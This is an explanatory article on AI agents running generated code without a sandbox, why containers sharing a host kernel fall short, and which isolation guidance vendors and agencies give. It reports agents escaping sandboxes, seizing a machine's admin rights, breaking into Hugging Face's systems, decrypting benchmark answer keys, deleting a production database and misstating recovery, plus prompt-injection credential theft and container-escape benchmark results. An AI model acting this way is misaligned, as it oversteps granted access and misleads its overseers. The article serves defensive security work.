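# Running AI-Generated Code Without a Sandbox, and the Rule Against Sharing a Kernel with Valuable Systems

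## What does the rule forbid, and what does sharing a kernel mean?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading the results. One of those tools usually runs code. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex write a script, run it, look at the error message and try again, often within seconds and with nobody reading the script first. A rule now common in security practice forbids running AI-generated code on the same kernel as valuable systems. The kernel is the core of an operating system, which controls memory, files, devices and permissions. A valuable system is anything whose loss, change or disclosure would matter, such as a production database, a password or another customer's work.

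The code can do damage because the model made a mistake or because someone else steered it. In an attack called prompt injection, the agent reads text and follows it as an instruction, which its operator never intended. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide to running the company's Claude agents, gives the example of odd instructions in a project's README file. Whoever plants the text gains some influence over code that will run with the agent's permissions. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from the AI Red Team at the chip maker NVIDIA, treats prompt injection as the primary threat to coding agents.

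### From the model's text to the kernel

Suppose an analyst asks an agent to chart monthly sales from a spreadsheet. The model produces text that includes a tool call, which names a tool and gives the script to run with it in a fixed format. The script has not run yet. An ordinary program around the model, often called the harness, finds the tool call and may check it against a list of permitted commands or show it to the analyst for approval. The harness then starts a process, which is a running program with its own memory and permissions.

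The new process inherits the analyst's user account from the harness. By default it also inherits the environment variables, short settings in which developers often keep passwords and access keys. So unless someone has restricted it, the script can do whatever the analyst is allowed to do. According to the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security guidance, many developers let their agents run commands without asking and with the developer's full permissions. This is sandbox-free execution, meaning that the code runs outside a sandbox, an environment that limits what code can read, change and reach, whatever the code tries. The paper *SideKernel* (2026) reports that most users of coding agents run them without a sandbox, though it calls the evidence anecdotal.

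A process can calculate in its own memory without the kernel. To open a file, send data over the network or start another process, it must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The script makes such a call when it opens the spreadsheet. The processor then switches from the restricted mode in which programs run to a privileged mode reserved for the kernel. The kernel checks the process's account against the file's permissions and returns either access or an error. It also applies any extra restrictions at this point, such as those set through Landlock, a Linux feature that confines a process to listed directories. NVIDIA uses Landlock in a sandbox called OpenShell and says the kernel blocks a forbidden access before the file operation completes.

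These checks depend on the account and the rules attached to the process, not on who wrote the code. A line the model wrote because of a hidden instruction passes as easily as one the analyst typed.

The harness's own check comes a step earlier and applies only to the tool call. NVIDIA points out that the application loses all visibility and control once a subprocess takes over, so an approved command can start one that the list forbids. Anthropic's guide describes a similar limit in Claude Code, which asks for approval before running a command that it recognises as deleting a critical directory. The guide calls this "a permission gate, not a sandbox". The rule concerns kernels rather than tool calls because a script's processes must still go through a kernel to request files and network connections, however indirectly the script starts them.

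### What control of the kernel gives

Linux has roughly 340 system calls, with tens of millions of lines of C code behind them, according to shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026), an engineer's survey of the field. Code of that size contains errors, and some of them let a process change the kernel's memory, which it should never be able to touch.

Compromising the kernel has such wide consequences because the kernel's memory holds the permissions themselves, including the number that identifies each process's account, the tables that assign physical memory to each process, and the Landlock rules. Code that can rewrite these records doesn't have to defeat each protection separately. It can make itself the administrator, read the memory of a running database and any passwords loaded there, alter any file on the attached disks, and stop or impersonate any other program. Disk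 encryption helps little because a running system has already unlocked its disks. Keeping a key in a separate hardware module helps somewhat more, since the attacker can't copy the key out, but the attacker can probably still make the module use it.

Red Hat (2026), the Linux company, applies this reasoning to OpenShell. Landlock, the system-call filter and the network proxy all depend on a trustworthy kernel, so an attacker who corrupts kernel memory can defeat all three. OpenShell's supervisor and proxy also run on the same kernel as the agent's code, so the attack could corrupt them too. Red Hat has an interest in the conclusion because it offers a separate-kernel product, but the argument follows from how operating systems work. It concerns how severe such an attack would be, and doesn't address the empirical question of how often usable errors of this kind turn up.

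### Process, container and virtual machine

People use "isolated" for very different arrangements. One test sorts most of them: when the code makes a system call, which kernel handles it?

An ordinary process uses the host kernel, which is the kernel of the machine it runs on. A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the machine, with its own file tree, process list, and network connections. It looks like a separate computer from the inside, but Anthropic explains that system calls from a standard container also go directly to the host kernel.

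A virtual machine (VM), by contrast, is a simulated computer with its own kernel, the guest kernel, and the processor's hardware keeps it apart from the host. The script's request to open a file goes to the guest kernel, which looks on the guest's own disk. According to gVisor, a sandbox project, the only way out is a "VM exit", an event that occurs in certain circumstances and is handled by the hypervisor, the software that creates VMs and keeps them separate. A script that takes over the guest kernel controls the simulated computer and everything on it, but that alone doesn't give it control of the host.

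*SideKernel* also divides sandboxes into shared-kernel and separate-kernel designs, and adds a group for language runtimes such as WebAssembly. Code in these runtimes makes no system calls and can only use functions that the surrounding program supplies. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) offers some evidence that the classification matters in practice. It compared five products and found that containers, user-space kernels and microVMs (small VMs built to start quickly) differed cleanly on every architectural measure, while products within one class did not.

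gVisor itself strains the test. It is a user-space kernel, a program that sits between the code and the host kernel and answers most system calls itself. For the rest of its work it relies on about 70 host system calls, by shayon.dev's count. Does the code share the host's kernel, then? NVIDIA calls gVisor an intermediate measure, better than a fully shared kernel but with potentially weaker guarantees than full virtualisation. Anthropic gives gVisor and VMs the same rating, "Excellent (with correct setup)", and warns that VMs aren't automatically the safer of the two. An organisation that adopts the rule has to settle this for itself.

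The term "kernel-level isolation" can also mislead. In Anthropic's guide, it means gVisor or a separate VM. On NVIDIA's product pages for OpenShell, it means Landlock and system-call filtering, both of which the shared host kernel enforces, so a product described this way can still break the rule.

Whether code shares a kernel also depends on which system you compare it with. On a Mac, Docker, the common container software, runs all its containers inside a single Linux VM. Code in one container therefore shares a kernel with every other container, but not with macOS. A database password in another container is on the same kernel as the code, while a password that exists only in macOS is not.

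### Three strengths of the rule

The rule has no single author, and its strictness depends on what counts as valuable and how far apart things have to be. It comes in roughly three strengths:

- The production version forbids sharing a kernel with production systems. A company can comply by giving all its agents one large development machine, where they run side by side and keep their access keys.
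- The tenant version forbids sharing a kernel with any other tenant (another customer or user of the same service) or with any credential. Code from different customers needs different kernels, and passwords and access tokens have to stay off all of them.
- The hardware version forbids sharing a physical machine. VMs on one host still depend on the same processor and the same hypervisor, and a flaw in either could carry an attack across.

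Extending the rule from production systems to other tenants matters most for companies that run code for many customers at once. They can't remove everything valuable from the machine, because the other customers' workloads are what they need to protect. For these companies, shayon.dev argues that AI-generated code needs "a real boundary", either gVisor or a microVM, while a container with a system-call filter is probably fine for code that its owner wrote and reviewed. Neither NVIDIA's guidance nor Anthropic's goes as far as the hardware version of the rule.

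### Moving the code or moving the valuables

All three versions of the rule concern AI-generated code and valuable systems being in the same place, so an organisation can separate them by moving either one. It can leave its database where it is and run the agent's script in a VM, or leave the script on a bare machine and remove everything valuable from that machine. Even the hardware version allows the script to run as an ordinary process, without a sandbox, on a spare computer that holds only public data and no passwords.

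Credentials are the hard case because agents have to log in to services. Anthropic recommends a proxy outside the agent's boundary. The agent sends a request without a key, and the proxy adds the key and forwards the request, so the agent never sees the key.

Where the proxy runs makes a difference that is easy to miss. In the guide's container set-up, the proxy runs on the host and the container reaches it through a shared socket. The key is out of the script's sight but still on the script's kernel, which is the weakness that Red Hat found in OpenShell. In the guide's VM set-up the proxy also runs on the host, but the script has a guest kernel beneath it, and the key is now on a different one. The pattern is the same in both, and only the VM arrangement satisfies the tenant version. (Putting the proxy on another machine would repair the container one.)

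A machine that complies with the rule at first may well stop complying within days as valuable data builds up on it. A sandbox that runs for weeks collects cached credentials and proprietary code from earlier projects, and NVIDIA advises organisations to destroy it after each task or rebuild it on a schedule, for example weekly. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), which describes a design for running agents on Kubernetes (software that manages containers across many machines), calls for a new sandbox for each session, because reusing one across users lets one user's session contaminate another's.

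### Who states the rule, and how firmly

NVIDIA comes close to the full rule. Its red team advises running agentic tools in a fully virtualised environment, "isolated from the host kernel at all times". But it lists this as a recommended control, below three it calls mandatory: limits on network destinations, a block on writing files outside the agent's workspace, and a block on changing the agent's configuration files.

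The ranking seems to reflect how attackers behave more than the overhead of virtualisation, which NVIDIA says is often modest compared with that of the calls to the language model. The mandatory controls stop simple techniques that the team has seen in practice, and the team lists kernel flaws among the risks that remain once those controls are in place. An attacker who can read an access key and post it to a website doesn't need a kernel flaw. Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows*, which passed the advice on to the college's developers in May 2026, keeps the same order, with three "non-negotiables" first and virtualisation among the strong recommendations that follow.

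Anthropic's guide makes the rule depend on the deployment. It covers everything from one developer's laptop to a service that handles many customers' data, and not every deployment is expected to need maximum security. Anthropic's lightweight sandbox shares the host kernel, so the company acknowledges that a kernel flaw "could theoretically enable escape". It considers this risk acceptable for some threat models, and the sandbox a significant improvement for many single developers and automated build systems. For services with many tenants, or agents that process untrusted content, it says the extra isolation of gVisor is often worth the overhead.

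NVIDIA and Anthropic disagree less than this suggests. Both accept that a kernel flaw can defeat a shared-kernel sandbox, and neither treats a separate kernel as the first measure to take. NVIDIA recommends one generally, while Anthropic wants readers to assess the threat first. That seems right for a guide with such a wide audience, though a careless reader could conclude that sharing a kernel is acceptable in their own case.

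*Containing the Autonomous Operator* is firmer than either. It argues that agents that execute generated code need stronger isolation than a standard container, because code can escape a container through a single kernel vulnerability. It accepts both gVisor and VMs as strong enough.

In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) argue that containers and microVMs suit agent code poorly because both bring extra privileges, disk images to maintain and slower starts. They built a sandbox that confines a process on the shared kernel. On their own workstation, it added about 5 milliseconds to start-up and didn't measurably slow a Redis database. These figures are good evidence that isolation doesn't need much overhead, but they don't address what happens if the kernel itself has a flaw.

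Standards bodies and governments are less specific. OWASP (2025) lists "Unexpected Code Execution" among the ten main risks of agentic applications and gives an incident involving the early agent AutoGPT as its example. The entry's title describes a danger that can have several remedies, so citing it as an endorsement of separate kernels would be a mistake.

On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026), the American cyber-security agency, announced joint guidance from six agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Australian version, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), advises organisations to isolate and segment agents, put high-risk agents in distinct domains, and keep agents from writing to logs. It doesn't mention kernels, containers or virtual machines, so its wording doesn't rule out a container on a shared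 host.

The agencies strongly urge organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. An organisation that fully followed this advice would have little worth stealing on the same kernel as the agent. In July, Australia's agency repeated the general advice to isolate agents, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. The specific demand for a separate kernel has so far come from vendors, engineers and researchers.

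### One script in three places

A hidden instruction in the analyst's spreadsheet could lead the model to write a script that draws the chart but also searches for credentials and sends any it finds to an outside address.

In the first column of the table below, the script runs as an ordinary process on the company's database server, under an administrator's account. In the second, it runs in a container on that server and can access only the spreadsheet's folder on the host. In the third, it runs in a VM on another physical machine, with a copy of the spreadsheet and no credentials. None of the three setups restricts network destinations.

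| What the script can reach | Process on the database server | Container on that server | VM on another machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The spreadsheet | Yes | Yes, through the shared folder | Yes, a copy |
| The database's files on disk | Yes | No | No |
| Credentials | All that the administrator can read | Only those in the container or the shared folder | Only those that somebody copied in |
| Other programs on the server | Can inspect and stop them | Can't see them | Can't see them |
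| Outside addresses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The database over the network | Yes | If the network allows it and the script has a password | If the network allows it and the script has a password |
| Everything on the server, after a flaw in the kernel beneath the script | Yes | Yes | No, only the VM's own contents |

The process on the database server doesn't need to exploit any flaw, because it only opens files that its account is allowed to open. Anthropic says it would find things like cloud access keys, plain-text Git passwords, Kubernetes cluster credentials, and private keys. With a low-privilege account, the process could read far less, because the kernel would return errors for most of these files.

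The container does much better than the bare process on nearly every line, and it may be enough for a script that only looks for files in the usual places. The rule addresses the last line, where the container does no better because the same kernel handles the system calls of both. With the VM, an attacker would need a further flaw, in the hypervisor or the processor, to reach the host.

Inside the VM, the script can still send anything it can read, including the sales figures, to outside addresses, which is why shayon.dev calls compute isolation only half the problem. A separate kernel also doesn't protect the database from a script that has the password. If somebody gives the VM an administrator's login so that the script can fetch newer figures, the script can delete the tables through an ordinary database connection, even though every kernel is working as designed.

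## What goes wrong when an agent runs code with no sandbox?

The script on the database server ran with no sandbox, and many agents run all their code that way. Some developers choose this for convenience. Others use software that runs code directly on the machine by default, or when a container fails to start.

### How code comes to run without a sandbox

The most direct way for an application to run a model's code is to pass it to an interpreter, the program that runs code in a language such as Python, inside the application's own process. The kernel prevents separate processes from accessing each other's memory, but it doesn't isolate code within a single process. The model's code can therefore read whatever the application holds in memory, including keys and open database connections, without going through the kernel.

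Many developers build agents with a framework, a library of ready-made parts. A framework often includes a local executor, which runs the model's code in a new process on the same machine. That process has its own memory, but it runs under the application's account and usually inherits its environment variables. Coding agents tend to get a shell, the command line for controlling a computer. The shell runs under the developer's account, so the model can start any program the developer can, including cloud tools that are already logged in.

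MetaGPT, an open-source framework for groups of cooperating agents, had a flaw of the in-process kind. Version 0.8.1 ran a piece of text as Python without properly checking it, according to the flaw's entry in the CVE Program's public register, *Foundation Agents MetaGPT actionoutput_str_to_mapping Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026). An attacker could run code over the network with the permissions of MetaGPT's service account, without logging in. The severity rating is 9.8 out of 10. Zero Day Initiative (2026), the research programme that found the flaw, says in an advisory of the same title that it told the developers in September 2025 and asked twice for updates. It published the advisory in January 2026 without a fix, and its only advice was to restrict interaction with the product.

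The register describes the dangerous text as supplied by a user, so MetaGPT isn't a proven case of a model's output causing the damage. CrewAI, another framework, comes closer because its Code Interpreter Tool ran Python that the agents themselves had written. The tool normally ran this code in a Docker container, but when it couldn't reach Docker, it switched to a restricted form of Python. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026), code could break out of those restrictions, so an attacker who influenced the agent through prompt injection could run any code they chose. CrewAI conceded that the tool switched without notifying users and that they might expect Docker's isolation to hold throughout.

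Smolagents, a framework from the AI company Hugging Face, relied on a similar restriction, which also failed. INCIBE, Spain's national cyber-security institute, reports in *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) that attackers could get round the checks in version 1.14.0 and compromise the host. Restricted interpreters are meant to remove the dangerous parts of a language while leaving enough of it to be useful. Removing every dangerous part is hard, and code that gets past the restrictions has all the application's permissions.

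### What the frameworks do by default

LangChain, one of the best-known frameworks, has a shell tool for agents. According to LangChain's *ShellToolMiddleware*, the shell has full access to the host unless the developer chooses another execution policy, and it inherits the parent process's environment variables unless the developer supplies others. LangChain reasonably recommends the full-access policy for agents that already run inside a container or VM, but it is the default wherever the agent runs. The tool can also remove secrets from a command's output before the model reads it, but it does so after the command has run, and LangChain warns that this doesn't stop the command from sending the secrets elsewhere.

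Strands Agents, a framework from Amazon Web Services, also runs code on the host when the developer configures no sandbox, but the component that does so is called NotASandboxLocalEnvironment, a name that *strands.sandbox.not_a_sandbox_local_environment* describes as deliberately blunt.

Microsoft's AutoGen has a function that picks an executor for developers who haven't chosen one. It uses Docker when it is available and otherwise runs the code locally with a warning, according to Microsoft's *autogen_ext.code_executors*. Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_ext.code_executors* shows that the function also runs code locally when Docker is available but its Docker executor fails to initialise. A developer at a keyboard will probably see the warning, but on a server it may go into a log that nobody reads, and a team that checked its isolation at launch could lose it the next time Docker has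 a fault. It is safer for the tool to "fail closed", which means running nothing until the container is back.

AutoGen now gets bug fixes and security patches but no new features, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*. Microsoft (2026) presents Agent Framework as the successor to AutoGen, and its defaults are stricter. An early version from April 2026 includes a local shell tool that Microsoft's *agent-framework-tools* describes as "not a sandbox". The tool asks a person to approve every command, and developers must set an option called `acknowledge_unsafe` to turn this off. Microsoft recommends a different tool for untrusted shell commands, which runs them in a Docker container with no network access, and a microVM for untrusted code. The container still shares the host's kernel, so only the microVM would satisfy the stricter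 versions of the rule.

CrewAI removed its code interpreter, and its *Code Interpreter* page now directs users to outside sandbox services such as E2B and Modal. The old tool had an `unsafe_mode`, off by default, that ran code directly on the host.

Some of these companies specify where host access is appropriate. LangChain considers a similar shell component in its Deep Agents library appropriate for personal development machines, but not for production servers or any system that processes untrusted input. It also accepts automated build systems if they manage their secrets properly. That condition is important because build systems often hold the keys for publishing a company's software.

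### Plain error

LangChain's *Sandboxes* justifies isolation on the ground that nobody can predict what an agent might do. The simplest unpredictable thing is a mistake.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. He reported on social media that the agent had deleted his production database after he had told it to change nothing without permission. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones.

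Press reports emphasized the agent's statement that it had "panicked", but a model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence. The cause also matters less here than the agent's working connection to live data during development, which meant one wrong command was enough to damage that data. Masad's remedy is close to the production version of the rule, although it separates databases rather than kernels.

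Security plans can easily overlook an agent's mistakes because they involve no attacker. NVIDIA expressly excludes inaccurate model output from its sandboxing guidance and treats it as the user's responsibility. Its controls would still limit some mistakes, since a process that can't write outside its workspace can't accidentally delete files outside it.

### Overzealous pursuit of a task

An agent can also cause harm while trying to do what it was asked. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to complete a task. It says other Claude models searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test, or worked out which benchmark they were taking and decrypted its answer key. Anthropic mentions these cases in one sentence and gives no counts, so it is unclear how often this happens.

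In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The agents used a shared login to fetch software packages from an internal service, and they began leaving notes for one another there, which grew into an unauthorised message board. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 93% of the tasks they discussed on the board were ones that no model has ever solved, although such tasks make up only 22% of the test (198 of 898).

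Agents seem to look for an unintended route when the intended one is closed. Time may also have contributed. OpenAI found that agents with a larger reasoning allowance were more likely to join the message board, and an agent stuck on an impossible task presumably keeps going for longer.

The pattern also appeared outside hacking tests. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site and make it show a particular time, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings, found that its browser ran with administrator rights, and used them to take control of the machine and change the time. The training process rewarded the result, which may have made the model more likely to try something similar again. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during one of the training runs for the model behind the incident.

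These agents worked in sandboxes, and OpenAI had left out the safeguards that it uses in its products, so the figures don't give a rate for an ordinary coding assistant. But many ordinary tasks can't be done as stated, because a file is missing or a password has expired. An agent with a developer's full permissions may then try another route, such as a different password it finds in the next folder, without having to break out of anything.

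### Injected instructions

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic ran a phishing exercise on the company's staff. An employee received an email that looked like a colleague's request for help, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Most of the prompt was routine, but one step told Claude to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. In 25 tries of the same prompt, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

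The 96% success rate is for one prompt that the researcher had written to succeed, not for injected instructions in general. Prompt injection also more often arrives in a file or web page that the agent reads, where the model has some chance of noticing that the text conflicts with what the user wants. Here, the hostile text came through the user, which made a conflict harder to notice. Anthropic says a human contractor would have done the same with that script, and concludes that only limits on the environment work in this situation. Either blocking the outside address or using a sandbox without access to the credentials file would have been enough.

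After the exercise, staff posted the working prompt in Anthropic's Slack to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack, so the company added a distinctive string of text to the thread to help it notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Malicious packages

An agent rarely writes all the code that it runs. A script to chart monthly sales will probably use a plotting library, which depends on other libraries. If one is missing, the agent can install it from a public registry where almost anyone may publish. The package runs with the same permissions as the script, and some packages run code during installation, before the script starts. An agent can therefore run malicious code even if its model makes no mistakes and reads no hostile text.

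CrewAI warned users of its old tool that libraries an agent installed could contain malicious code. For that reason, the tool's restricted fallback blocked the installation of arbitrary libraries, while the recommended Docker mode installed whatever the agent listed. The container was supposed to limit the damage, but it had access to the developer's current working directory.

According to Anthropic, any outside resource brings two separate risks, hostile code and hostile text. Pinning a package's version, verifying its signature and reading its source all help against hostile code, but the usual audit misses text that could steer the agent. Software on someone else's server is even harder to vet, because its owner can change it after the user approves it.

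CrewAI and Anthropic warn of this danger but don't report losses from it, so this is weaker evidence than the phishing exercise. People also face the danger without AI. Anthropic observes that the typical Claude Code user already installs packages from untrusted sources several times a week. An agent installs them faster, and often with no one there who might notice an odd name.

### Would better-aligned models remove the need for isolation?

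A model that made fewer mistakes, respected limits and ignored planted instructions would have avoided several of these losses. So perhaps developers can drop isolation as alignment (making models behave as people intend) improves. Some published figures support this view. Anthropic reports that single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeed about 0.1% of the time on a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks from the security company Gray Swan. OpenAI tested how often its models attacked infrastructure outside their task in ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and surrounding software from its coding product Codex could cut that rate by more than 99%.

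These are companies' measurements of their own models, and OpenAI's is a relative figure from one test that it created after the incident. Even if the figures are accurate, the remaining failures matter. Anthropic's attack success rate rises to 5–6% when the attacker gets 100 tries and can adapt between them. Its automatic check on Claude Code's actions catches about 83% of overeager behaviour before it happens, so about one case in six gets through. In older documentation for smolagents, Hugging Face said the likelihood of harm was low but "still non-zero" with well-known models from trusted providers, and it told users to isolate the code anyway.

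Alignment also can't prevent every incident. In the phishing exercise, Claude did what its user had asked. A malicious package can do harm even if the model does everything right, because the harmful code comes from somebody else and the model may never read it.

The risk also depends on how much damage one failure can do. Anthropic says it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected outright a year earlier. If failures become ten times rarer but each does twenty times the damage, the expected loss doubles. These numbers are only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. Anthropic also finds that more capable models make fewer obvious errors than weaker ones but are better at finding unexpected ways around restrictions.

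The objection is right about harm inside the sandbox. An agent with permission to edit a folder can ruin everything in it, and a boundary around the folder won't prevent that, so the owner depends on the model's judgement and on backups. But the developers who know most about their models' alignment still isolate the code their models write. Anthropic runs the code that Claude writes in its chat product under gVisor, and since the incident OpenAI has required virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted model code.

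### Permissions the code already had

Hardly any of these losses involved a kernel flaw. Lemkin's agent could already write to the live database. The employee's account could read the cloud credentials, so Claude Code could too. OpenAI's agents built their message board with the login OpenAI had given them for fetching packages, and the company confirms they exploited no vulnerability to do it. The flaw in MetaGPT was a software vulnerability, but it was in the application, and the attacker's code ran with the service account's permissions.

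A separate kernel can't protect a database from a script that has the password, and it would have done little to protect Lemkin's database or OpenAI's package service. A read-only connection for Lemkin's agent and individual, limited logins for OpenAI's agents would have been better remedies.

The credentials are different, because a virtual machine would have protected them if nobody had copied the file into it. A container without the file would also have protected them, as would a rule in the host's kernel that blocked access to it. In cases like this, much of the benefit of moving code to another kernel comes from leaving the developer's files and credentials behind. A process on a developer's laptop can reach almost everything the developer can unless someone thinks to block each item, while a new virtual machine has almost nothing in it until someone decides to add it.

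All this supports NVIDIA's ranking, which puts simpler limits ahead of a separate kernel. But once an organisation removes passwords and unneeded files, hostile code has fewer easy options, so an attacker has more reason to exploit a flaw in the kernel.

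## Why is a container not considered enough?

A container is the usual next step up from no sandbox. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) reports that much of the open-source agent software relies on ordinary Docker containers, while the largest hosting services typically use microVMs or gVisor. A container hides most of the host's files and passwords from a script, but only while the host's kernel works correctly.

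### How a container confines code

The Linux kernel has no separate object for a container. In *The Shared Kernel Is the Real Problem in Container Security*, Edera, which sells an alternative, describes a container as mostly a regular process with some extra records attached. Those records determine what the process can see, how much of the machine it can use and what it may ask the kernel to do. *Understanding and Hardening Linux Containers* (Grattafiori, 2016) names most of the mechanisms containers still use.

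Suppose the analyst's chart script runs in a container on the database server. Namespaces give the container its own version of some of the kernel's lists, such as those of running processes, mounted disks and network connections. When the script looks up which programs are running, it gets the container's list, which doesn't include the database. The script therefore has no way to name the database process, so it can't stop or inspect it.

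Control groups set limits on memory, processor time and the number of processes. If the script gets stuck in a loop that keeps claiming memory, the kernel stops it at the limit and the database keeps its share. This protects the server from overload but doesn't keep data secret.

Linux also divides the powers of root, the administrator's account, into separate capabilities. One allows a process to mount disks, another to reconfigure the network, another to load new code into the kernel. A container normally starts without most of them, so a script can run as root inside the container and still be unable to mount the server's disk.

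A system-call filter is a list of requests that the kernel refuses. It helps against kernel flaws as well as misuse, because a script can't exploit faulty code through a call it can't make. But the filter has to allow the calls that ordinary programs need, including those for opening files and usually for sending data, and those calls expose a lot of kernel code.

User namespaces make root inside the container an ordinary account outside it, so a script that escapes through a mistake in the set-up has few powers on the host. But a process can hold capabilities inside its own user namespace that it lacks on the host, and these can expose kernel code that only administrators could otherwise reach. According to Root.cz's *OVSwrap je chyba linuxového jádra umožňující získat roota skrz Open vSwitch*, a 2026 flaw called OVSwrap let an ordinary user without administrator rights on the host reach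 faulty networking code through a user namespace and become root.

All five mechanisms reduce the number of kernel flaws that a script can reach or the harm it can do by other routes. The kernel enforces all five, so a successful attack on it defeats them all. They may therefore give no more protection than a single layer against a script with a working kernel exploit, though they work as separate layers against a careless one.

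The layers are also hard to get right. Findlay, Barrera and Somayaji, who built a replacement called BPFContain, describe the existing layers as a "patchwork of mechanisms" whose policies are difficult to understand or audit.

### Three kinds of failure

A container's security can fail because of its settings, the software that sets it up, or the kernel, and each kind of failure has a different remedy. People often say that "containers aren't secure" without saying which one they mean.

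A misconfigured container has more access than it needs. To get a difficult program working, a developer might run the container in "privileged" mode, which restores nearly all of root's powers, or give it write access to the host's system files, or let it send commands to Docker itself. The software is all working as designed, so the remedy is to change the setting.

The container runtime is the host program that creates containers and starts processes in them. It needs considerable privileges on the host and handles files and requests from inside the container, so a bug in it can give the container access to the host even if every setting is sensible. The owner has to install a corrected runtime to fix such a bug.

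A kernel flaw can let code escape a container even if the container is configured well and its runtime has no flaws. Fixing the flaw requires a new kernel, which usually means restarting the machine and everything on it, so administrators tend to put it off.

The *Application Container Security Guide* (SP 800-190), from the US standards agency NIST (2017), lists all three separately. Sysdig's *NIST 800-190 Application Security Guide* reproduces the outline, where they appear as "vulnerabilities in the runtime", "insecure configurations" and "shared kernel". The shared kernel is listed under host risks, which makes sense because no setting on an ordinary container can remove it.

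### Testing whether agents can get out

In March 2026, Marchand and colleagues from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 scenarios that test whether an agent can find and use these failures. In each scenario, the model gets a command line inside a container with a known weakness and has to read a file outside the container. The model is told that it is in a container and must escape, but not which weakness is there. It has no search tool, and in most scenarios it is root inside the container.

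The researchers ran the container inside a VM, evidently because they didn't trust a container alone to hold a model that was trying to escape. The secret file is in the VM's file system, so a model that gets out of the container is still inside the VM. The researchers put no known weaknesses in the VM and excluded attacks on the hypervisor from the test.

Four scenarios concern orchestration software such as Kubernetes, eight concern the runtime layer and six concern the kernel layer. These layers don't quite match the three kinds of failure, because most of the runtime scenarios are misconfigurations. Sorted by cause, eight scenarios are misconfigurations, five are flaws in container or orchestration software and five are flaws in the kernel.

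The first round covered nine models, among them GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Each had five tries at each scenario and a budget of 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per try. The researchers report success by difficulty, from 1 to 5, rather than by layer:

- On levels 1 and 2, which should take a security professional less than half an hour, the large models had high success rates. Most of the obvious misconfigurations are here.
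- On level 3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of tries, with a confidence interval of 26% to 56%. This level includes two runtime flaws and three kernel flaws.
- On levels 4 and 5, no model succeeded.

AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* emphasises that models reliably escaped through common misconfigurations and that none solved the hardest scenarios, but its results don't show that weak settings were the only problem or that the kernel held. Of the five scenarios that nobody solved, three were in the orchestration layer and two in the kernel layer. The other four kernel scenarios were at levels 2 and 3, and the researchers report some success on several of the harder runtime and kernel tasks. During development, Opus 4.5 took over a machine through a different kernel flaw from the one the researchers had prepared for it.

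Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark* says that roughly half of all escape attempts by GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 succeeded against standard Docker isolation. The figure is about right, but the researchers had deliberately put a weakness into every container. It therefore measures how often these models could exploit an existing weakness, not how often real containers have one.

Edera then ran the 18 scenarios against its own product, which blocked 16 of them, and claimed an escape rate of zero for a properly configured deployment. One of the other two scenarios involved a folder that an operator had shared by mistake, so operators still need to check the settings even with stronger isolation.

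### What newer models have done

The finding that no model could solve the hardest scenarios held for about two months, until the researchers tested several newer models and revised the paper. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, solved every scenario at least once in five tries. It failed 14 of its 90 runs, and in all 14 it had crashed the sandbox. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 each failed about a third of their runs.

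Better models don't account for all of the improvement. The newer models had 100 million tokens per try, forty times the original budget, and success had already risen steadily with the budget in the first round. This gives defenders little reassurance, because attackers can also buy more tokens, and many of the original runs cost only about a dollar.

Across the newer models, 18 of the crashes disabled the VM itself, typically after an attack on the kernel. The researchers count a crash as a failure because it attracts attention and ends the attack. On a shared host, such a crash would also stop every other container, so even a failed attack on the kernel can do real damage.

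SandboxEscapeBench shows that a model can often find and use a known flaw without anyone telling it which flaw to look for. It doesn't measure how likely an organisation's own containers are to fail. The test had minimal monitoring and nobody tried to stop the models, and Marchand and colleagues warn against reading the results as the odds of a break-in at a defended company. The five kernel flaws in the test date from 2016 to 2022 and are fixed in current kernels.

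Marchand and colleagues recommend that developers treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They also cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which cautions that the separation in standard containers is generally not a strong boundary on its own. The Centre recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with a container inside the VM to remove unneeded privileges. This advice covers containers in general rather than AI-generated code, but it is much more specific than the joint government guidance on agents from May 2026.

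### The kernel flaws of 2026

How often, then, does an up-to-date kernel have a flaw that a container can't stop? In 2026 it happened several times.

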